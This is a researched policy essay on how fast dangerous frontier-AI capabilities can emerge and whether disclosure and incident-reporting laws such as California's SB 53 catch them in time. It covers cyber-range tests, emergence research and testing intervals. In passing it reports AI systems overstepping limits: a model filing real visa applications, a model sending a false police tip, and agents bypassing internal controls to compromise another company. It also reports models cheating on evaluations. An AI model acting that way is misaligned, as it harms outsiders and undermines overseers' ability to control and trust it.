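# Sudden Dangerous AI Capabilities and the Timing of Disclosure and Incident Reporting

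## When the rules look at an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the best-known ones, which most people use through products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Frontier models can have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as hacking autonomously, helping with biological weapons, or escaping human control.

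Several American states now have laws about this danger that rely heavily on disclosure. A company must publish how it manages the risk and report certain incidents once it discovers them. In California, the largest companies must also send officials regular summaries. Whether such rules protect anyone depends a good deal on timing, because a model's abilities change during training and can keep changing afterwards, and officials cannot respond to a danger before they hear of it.

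### The life of a frontier model

A model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, computers run the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, measure its errors and adjust the weights to reduce them. This takes weeks or months. Engineers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. A checkpoint is a working model that people can load, use and test while the main run continues.

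Developers usually then train the model further. They fine-tune it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Developers choose the data, the tasks and the amount of computing, but they do not program the resulting abilities directly, so they have to run tests to find out what the model can do.

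American state laws identify frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" under the act once it starts training a model and intends to use that much computing. Most of the duties that come with this status start well after training begins.

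An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers can run one on a checkpoint or on the finished model. The score depends partly on elicitation, the effort to bring out what the model can do by using prompts, tools, further training or computing time. Many evaluations now give the model a computer and a long task and let it act on its own, as an agent, so an accident can affect outsiders before the model has any outside users. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one such accident, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Testers had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them.

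Once a model works well enough, the company's own staff start using it to write code, run experiments or help build the next model. This internal use can begin long before release, and the company may decide never to release the model. SB 53 does not count internal use as deployment. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, except when the third party receives it mainly to develop or evaluate it.

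A model is released when outsiders get access to it through an app, a paid connection for developers, or a download of its weights. The company can still improve the model after release by training it further, letting it compute for longer on each problem, or giving it better scaffolding, which is software that equips a model with tools and lets it take actions. New scaffolding can make a model more capable without changing its weights. SB 53 requires new disclosures for a "substantially modified" model, but each large company describes in its own safety framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to count.

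### What sets a rule off

The timing of an oversight rule depends mainly on what triggers it, which can be a date, an event, a test result or a decision to release a model. SB 53 contains an example of each.

Under the date rule, a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The company may propose another reasonable schedule. A rule like this can apply before a model is released, but its timing doesn't depend on when a capability arises. If a capability is equally likely to arise on any day of the quarter, the average wait for the next summary is about six and a half weeks, and the longest is three months.

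An event rule requires a report because something has happened. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The incident could in principle occur at any stage, including training, but most of the act's categories presuppose that somebody has already been harmed. The gap between an event and its discovery, the detection lag, can be long. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October.

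Rules that depend on a test result can apply earliest, since a developer can test a checkpoint in the middle of training. The California Legislature requires large developers to describe how they set capability thresholds and what protective measures they apply when an assessment shows a serious risk. They must comply with their own document or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the companies choose the thresholds. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The act also ties the review of assessments to decisions to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and does not require a test at any fixed point during training.

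The last kind of rule is triggered by the decision to release a model. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report, which for large developers includes a summary of the risk assessments. This rule does not apply to a model that stays inside the company, and it only requires the developer to publish. A release gate is triggered by the same decision but is much stronger, because it forbids release until the model has met stated conditions.

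### The argument about timing

The case against relying on reports alone runs as follows.

1. A dangerous capability can arise faster than the interval between reviews.
2. Serious harm can follow before the next report falls due, or before the company releases the model at all.
3. Rules that start from a date or from harm then act too late.
4. So lawmakers or companies must fix some safeguards in advance.

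Step 3 relies on comparing two periods that both start when the capability arises. A rule can prevent a harm only if the wait until the rule applies, plus the time people need to respond, is shorter than the time until the harm. For a scheduled report, the wait is whatever remains of the reporting interval. For an incident report, it is the time until the event, plus the time taken to detect it, plus the legal deadline. If the event is itself the harm, the rule can only help prevent the next one, however short the deadline.

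An event rule can start from a near miss, before any harm occurs. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from the US standards institute and two security agencies, treats an agent's significant breach of its operator's controls as an incident from the moment it happens. As Hoefer notes, the breach counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The guidance also provides for sharing information about near misses. Such a rule could be early enough in many cases, provided the company notices the event.

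The sections "What it means for a capability to appear suddenly" and "How far a model can change between two evaluations" cover premise 1. The main evidence for premise 2 is in "The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test", which describes how OpenAI's agents got past internal controls and compromised another AI company's systems. Premise 3 depends on what actual rules require. "Annual and quarterly reports", "What counts as an incident and when it must be reported" and "Review after release and the power to withdraw a model" cover those rules. "Testing as a condition of release" and "If-then commitments and the margin they need" each describe a way to carry out step 4, and "The argument that reports are enough" gives the case against that step.

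Step 4 does not necessarily follow from the other three. A safeguard that lawmakers fix in advance may target the wrong models or the wrong danger, and it imposes a burden even if no danger comes. That worry strongly influenced the laws now in force.

### How the laws came to centre on transparency

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to put safeguards in place before anything went wrong. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting.

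Newsom vetoed the bill, but he agreed with its author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for "proactive guardrails". He objected that the bill's guardrails were not based on enough evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

Newsom then convened a group of experts to supply that evidence. Its leaders were the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June 2025 and included chapters on transparency and adverse event reporting. It did not endorse any bill. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, the report promoted a "trust, but verify" approach,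 and Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based the next bill on its recommendations.

Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law firm ZwillGen lists the requirements from the vetoed bill that SB 53 left out, including yearly outside audits, a shutdown capability and safety procedures before training. The pre-training procedures matter most for timing because they would have applied before the model existed.

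New York followed in December 2025, when its governor signed the RAISE Act, and Illinois had approved S.B. 315 by the middle of 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from a Washington think tank, finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring outside evaluation.

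*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie study of how to implement SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which writing rules too early may entrench the wrong policy, while writing them too late may leave people exposed. According to the study, the act eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. Reports can serve that modest aim even if they arrive slowly. But the California Legislature made a stronger claim in its findings, that timely incident reporting lets the government respond effectively "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The argument about timing casts doubt on this second claim.

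### No general federal duty

Outside those states, a developer may not have to report to anyone. In a September Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. More general laws cover some incidents. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. But a company that sees something alarming in a test, with no leak and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear obligation to tell the public.

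The White House has pressed companies harder since then. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said that notifying the government of incidents was "not optional". Their statement left enforcement and penalties unclear (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and its first formal meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

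By mid-November, task force officials had suggested that agencies limit enforcement over cybersecurity incidents for at least the next 12 months so that companies would be more willing to report them, according to *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. On 3 December, six companies accepted deadlines for internal controls and for hiring outside safety auditors under a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

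Congress has introduced AI bills but passed none into law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious proposals on frontier AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators test models before internal use and before release. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

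## What it means for a capability to appear suddenly

Whether a capability is sudden depends on the rule that is supposed to catch it. It counts as sudden if it becomes usable, or if somebody first notices it, in less time than people need to respond under that rule. A capability that takes ten weeks to develop would be sudden for an official who gets a report every quarter, but not for a company that tests its model every Monday.

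A capability can appear suddenly in several quite different ways. In a jump with scale, one model lacks an ability and a larger model trained in much the same way has it, with little gradual improvement in between. In other cases, a model improves steadily but becomes useful abruptly, once it is good enough for some purpose, such as finishing a cyberattack without human help.

A jump can also come from better elicitation, which lets a model that failed last week succeed with the same weights. Sometimes only people's knowledge changes, because the model had the ability all along but nobody had run a test that would reveal it.

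| Event | What changed | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Jump with scale | The model, abruptly | Even graded scores leap from one size or checkpoint to the next, in the same test set-up |
| Crossed threshold | The model, gradually | Graded scores climb steadily while the success rate on the whole task leaps |
| Better elicitation | The prompts, tools or computing budget | The same weights score much higher in the new set-up than in the old one |
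| Late discovery | Only what people know | An older saved copy of the model also passes the new test |

Outsiders can rarely run these checks, which require saved checkpoints, graded scores and a stable test set-up. A single published pass rate for each model isn't enough to identify which event occurred.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made the idea of a jump with scale prominent. It defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. Researchers already knew that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as developers add computing, but performance on some tasks did not follow this pattern. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude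 of training computation, then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but not until about 10^23 operations.

Experts could also misread why a model failed. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that a different architecture might help. Google's PaLM, which had broadly the same design but was trained with roughly eight times as much computing, later passed the test. All these models are tiny by current standards and far too small for SB 53 to cover.

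In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. An exact-match test gives a model no credit for getting four digits out of five right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises smoothly, the score for complete answers can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them as writing that other measures show "smooth, continuous, predictable changes" in performance. When they replotted earlier results with such measures, they found mostly smooth curves. They allowed that some real discontinuities could exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

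Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They warned that exact-match scoring can make many small gains look like one large one, and on six tasks they found that the loss was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

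Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the scoring explanation on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. They scored a series of checkpoints by the share of correct answers, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the squared error of its predicted probabilities. All three measures began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a clearer counterexample, a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, so the barrier is in the model rather than the scoring.

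Schaeffer's group was right that a jump on a graph does not prove a jump in the model, but some jumps remain under a different measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks abrupt under pass-or-fail scoring but smooth under finer scoring. Perhaps it should not in a theory of how models learn, but for a regulator it matters more which measure the harm follows. Harm often depends on finishing the task, which is what pass-or-fail scoring measures. Finer scoring is still valuable because someone who tracks it may see the jump coming.

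### Attempts to predict the jumps

Researchers have recently tried to find out how much warning is possible. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of small public models with saved checkpoints. They examined five model sizes, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. When a model learned the task, its probability of giving the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints. The timing of this rise varied from run to run, and some of the smallest models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes.

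The researchers also traced the jump to the model learning which earlier parts of the text to attend to, which happened at the same time. When they copied those attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too. This is better evidence of an abrupt internal change than the shape of a curve. It also means a developer who repeats a training recipe cannot assume an ability will appear at the same point.

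The timing may still be predictable within a run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small models on an artificial language and tried to predict when each would learn to copy repeated sequences. Before that ability appears, the model forms an internal component that attends to the previous word. The order in which the runs formed this component almost exactly matched the order in which they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The component's formation gave a median warning of 975 training steps, or about 15% of training. The training loss predicted the order equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the jump had practically begun.

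Howe then tried to make the method fail by designing a language in which the early component was useful for something else. The alarm went off falsely in all ten runs in which the model could not learn to copy. Requiring an early change in the model's behaviour as well removed these false alarms. The method only works for a specific ability whose internal precursor researchers already know, and Howe limits the result to small models. To get the same warning about autonomous hacking, a company would first have to find the precursors of hacking, which draws on many skills at once.

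Other researchers extrapolate from performance instead of studying internal components. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a 2024 approach in which researchers fine-tune smaller models so that an ability emerges sooner, then use the shift to estimate when it will emerge in larger ones. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that forecasts of performance on particular tasks have been much noisier than forecasts of loss. This is partly because later training often brings out latent abilities, so models trained with similar amounts of computing can perform very differently. Officials cannot yet use any of this work to reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear in a frontier model.

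### Fifty steps in a row

Even smooth progress can surprise people. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, and it succeeds at each step independently with probability p. It then completes the task with probability p^50.

At 90% reliability per step, the model succeeds about 0.5% of the time. At 95% it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 61%. It needs about 98.6% reliability per step to complete half of its attempts.

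Suppose that a model's reliability on each step rises by one percentage point a month, from 90% to 99%, and that an official gets a reading every three months. The four readings for a single step would be 90%, 93%, 96% and 99%, while the success rates for the whole task would be about 0.5%, 3%, 13% and 61%. In the last quarter, step reliability rises by the same three points as in each earlier one, but the model goes from usually failing the task to usually succeeding. An official who sees only the success rate gets three low readings before the jump, and one who sees only step reliability has no obvious reason to worry unless somebody has worked out how many steps a dangerous task takes.

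This is why I would not treat smooth progress as reassuring in itself.

 It does make a warning possible, for someone who measures the individual steps and knows roughly where the threshold lies.

Steps in real tasks are not independent, which can make success more or less likely than the assumption of independence implies. The most important thing the assumption leaves out is recovery from mistakes. Suppose a model with 90% reliability notices every failed step and gets one more try, again with a 90% chance of success. It now gets past 99% of steps, so it completes the whole task 61% of the time instead of 0.5%. Learning to notice errors, or having the budget to retry, can therefore matter as much as cutting the error rate by nine-tenths.

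Steps also draw on shared skills. A model that cannot do one step at all fails every time, however good its average is. If training then supplies the missing skill, its success rate can rise much further than the formula predicts. An attacker may also try more than once. At 8% per attempt, ten independent attempts give about a 57% chance of at least one success. But a mistake in a defended network may alert someone who ends the attempt and prevents another.

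### The British network tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has run the most direct experiments on long tasks like these. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack and carry it out on its own.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. This was a sizeable but partial improvement in steps completed, while the number of finished attacks went from none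 to three. AISI gave the models initial access to the network, and the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier checkpoint had never done. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model release.

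AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The network follows many standard defensive practices and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no planted route for the model to find. In results published on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)).

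Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault, and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12. The newer model was also faster and cheaper, with a median successful run that took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

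The test conditions limit what these results show. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with them. The range had automated protections but no security team watching and responding, and it was smaller than most company networks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. However, better tools or a larger budget could have improved the models' results, and Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the results as a lower bound.

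The results on Zero Energy went from no successes to all successes, which could reflect a jump in the models' abilities or smaller gains that crossed a threshold. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the range's design, headed its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But The Decoder reports that Sol nearly completed The Last Ones, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, found much smaller differences between the models on short, separate challenges. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in two categories where Sol had averaged 94% and 85%, and the two were practically level in a third. Modest gains on short challenges and a very large gain on the full attack are roughly what a crossed threshold would produce, though there may also have been a real jump in some skill that only the long attack required.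 AISI observed both Astra models doing original security research, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

### The same model with a larger budget

Sol may also have failed because of how it was tested. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, different prompting or more tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). A cap on tokens limits how long a model can plan, check its work and try again.

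AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how much token caps matter by varying the number of tokens available for each task while keeping the models' weights fixed. In a set of narrow cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models in the study, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the measured trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The horizon doubled in a little under two-thirds of the time it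 took at the smaller budget.

These gains did not appear on a healthcare benchmark, where every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. Extra computing helped most where an agent could check its own work and recover from mistakes, as it often can in programming and hacking. This pattern is consistent with second tries raising the chance of success.

AISI sensibly uses a low token cap in its long-running trend, both to keep results comparable over time and because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. But a score under a low cap is weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A cap of 2.5 million would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through. The median run cost $168,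 which almost any criminal group with access to the model without its safeguards could afford.

Late discovery is harder to measure because it concerns abilities that nobody has tested for. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that "we likely do not know the full scope" of what language models could do from a prompt, and this is still true. GPT-6 Astra may have been able to break into a network like Zero Energy for some time before AISI tested it on one. In August, OpenAI had warned that it could not rule out its highest level of cyber risk for the forthcoming Astra model. It had placed Sol one level lower.

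A new test may reveal an ability that older models already had. The best available check is to run an older model on the same test, as AISI did with Sol. Sol's failures suggest that the ability is new, but only at the budget and with the prompts that AISI used. To settle whether it is new, AISI would have to give Sol a much larger budget and see whether it still failed.

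## How far a model can change between two evaluations

A company that tests its models every T months will usually notice a new capability some time after it arises. If the capability is equally likely to arise on any day, the next test is T/2 months away on average and T months at worst. If running the test, writing up the results and reading them takes another w months, the detection lag is T/2 + w months on average and T + w months at worst.

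The extra time w can be substantial. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, makes about 1,000 attempts at tasks in one of its standard evaluations. This could in theory be done in about a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, some tasks need fixing and people have to review runs for cheating, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how companies can comply with the bloc's AI Act, recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, according to METR's summary of frontier AI laws. If w is one month, testing every six months has an average lag of four months and a maximum of seven.

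### Growth between tests

Suppose that some measure of a model's ability doubles every d months. Between two tests it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d).

| Testing interval | Doubles every 3 months | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |
| Half-yearly | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Quarterly | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Monthly | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The measure keeps growing while evaluators run and report the test. If they test every six months, the measure doubles every four months, and each test takes a month to run and report, the measure can grow 3.4-fold before anyone reads the result.

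The formula also gives the longest interval that keeps growth below a chosen factor g: d × log₂(g) months. To keep growth under 50%, a company would have to test about every ten weeks if the measure doubles every four months, or about every seven and a half weeks if it doubles every three. An interval that once worked can become much too long when progress speeds up. If the doubling time halves, the growth factor between tests is squared, so yearly testing that used to allow eightfold growth would allow 64-fold growth.

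### Measured doubling times

The best-known estimates of d come from METR's time horizon, which resembles AISI's but usually refers to a success rate of 50% instead of 80%. METR gives an AI agent tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them. It then fits a curve that relates the time a person needs for a task to the agent's chance of success, and reads the horizon off that curve. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

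In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. METR's older set of tasks had given 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so the choice of tasks makes a noticeable difference.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

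*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a narrower skill, how efficiently a model uses experiments in AI research. The model designs experiments for eight research problems and interprets the results, while a second AI model, the same in every run, writes the code. A compute multiplier of 2 means the model needs half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3.

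Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months, compared with every 14.0 months before. The 95% confidence interval for the recent figure is 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the multiplier could grow between 2.3-fold and nearly 12-fold in six months. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the models' final scores, regardless of the compute used. By that measure, performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and did not accelerate. For the same models in the same experiments, the improvement over three months was therefore either twofold or about 15%, depending on the measure.

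Skill at AI research is not directly dangerous in the way hacking is, but it could shorten the doubling times of other abilities. METR looked for this effect inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

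Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI plausibly caused it, as a separate threshold. The company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

### Why the formula is only a rough guide

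None of these metrics measures danger. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so a doubled score need not mean doubled ability. For example, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, in METR's data, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

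Benchmark trends may also exaggerate progress on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, benchmarks implied time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

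METR's doubling times may not hold for every kind of work, but hacking may be one of the areas they fit best. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check whether an answer is correct. An attacker can often check just as easily whether an attack has worked. It is much harder to check whether advice on a biological weapon would work, so models' ability to give such advice may grow more slowly.

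The formula also holds only if growth is steady, but new models arrive at irregular intervals and improve by different amounts. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that METR's estimate rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. With a four-month doubling time, the estimate would have risen to less than 8 hours.

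GPT-6 Astra departed much further from a trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon on tasks done without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that models' horizon on such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Individual measurements can be even less certain than the trend. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek (2026). At a four-month doubling time, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

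ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with different treatments of the human completion times. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The result is therefore more useful for choosing a testing interval, which depends on the doubling time, than for deciding whether a model has already crossed a threshold, which depends on the horizon itself.

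### A theory of missed dangers

The detection lag at the start of this section assumes that a test finds every capability a model has. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what happens when tests are imperfect. The mathematical model is theoretical and uses illustrative numbers, not numbers fitted to a real testing programme.

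The model represents danger as a single number, y, that rises as AI improves. Each test can detect one level of danger, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. A test never detects a level that AI has not yet reached, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

How often evaluators miss a danger depends on the test sensitivity r(y), which is roughly how thoroughly their tests cover the levels around y. If the true level is y_t, the probability that they have detected nothing above a threshold y* is

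exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t.

If the sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−k(y_t − y*)). This chance shrinks as the AI's level y_t moves further past the threshold y*, because more tests can detect the crossing. The evaluators' average estimate settles at about 1/k below the true level, a shortfall that Bova and colleagues call the bias.

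In their first example, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI advances one level per time step. They compare a strong set of tests with a weak set a quarter as sensitive. The strong tests detect the crossing after half a step on average. The weak tests take one and a half steps on average and miss it entirely in just under 10% of cases.

The researchers then let the sensitivity of both sets drop to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests. The strong tests still catch the crossing about 90% of the time, because they cover the levels just above the threshold well. The weak tests now miss it 40% of the time. If the threshold is above the level where coverage drops, even the strong tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

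If evaluators put all their sensitive tests above level 6, where the dangers are most severe, they usually detect the crossing eventually, but about one step later than they would with even coverage. Until then they badly underestimate the danger, so they may not have prepared for it.

In another simulation, competitive pressure makes companies cut their spending on new tests as AI becomes more capable. Tests they paid for early keep the estimates accurate for a while, but just past the threshold the estimates fall far behind. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level of AI and tests for more severe dangers.

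The model implies that testing more often cannot make up for missing tests. A test that has missed a danger will keep missing it, so repeating the test provides no new information. Evaluators learn something new only when AI reaches a level that an existing test covers or when they add a test.

Real evaluations often have few tests at the highest capability levels. METR warns that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, and it had measured human times for only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. But nobody can yet put real numbers into Bova and colleagues' model. They acknowledge that test sensitivities are hard to infer from published evaluations, that real tests can produce false alarms, and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

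### Calendar, computing or checkpoint

A company can schedule tests by date, by the amount of computing it has used in training, or by checkpoint. Dates are easy for outsiders to verify. They also work after training has ended, when better scaffolding or a larger token budget can still make a model more capable. However, a date-based schedule does not account for how much training happens between tests.

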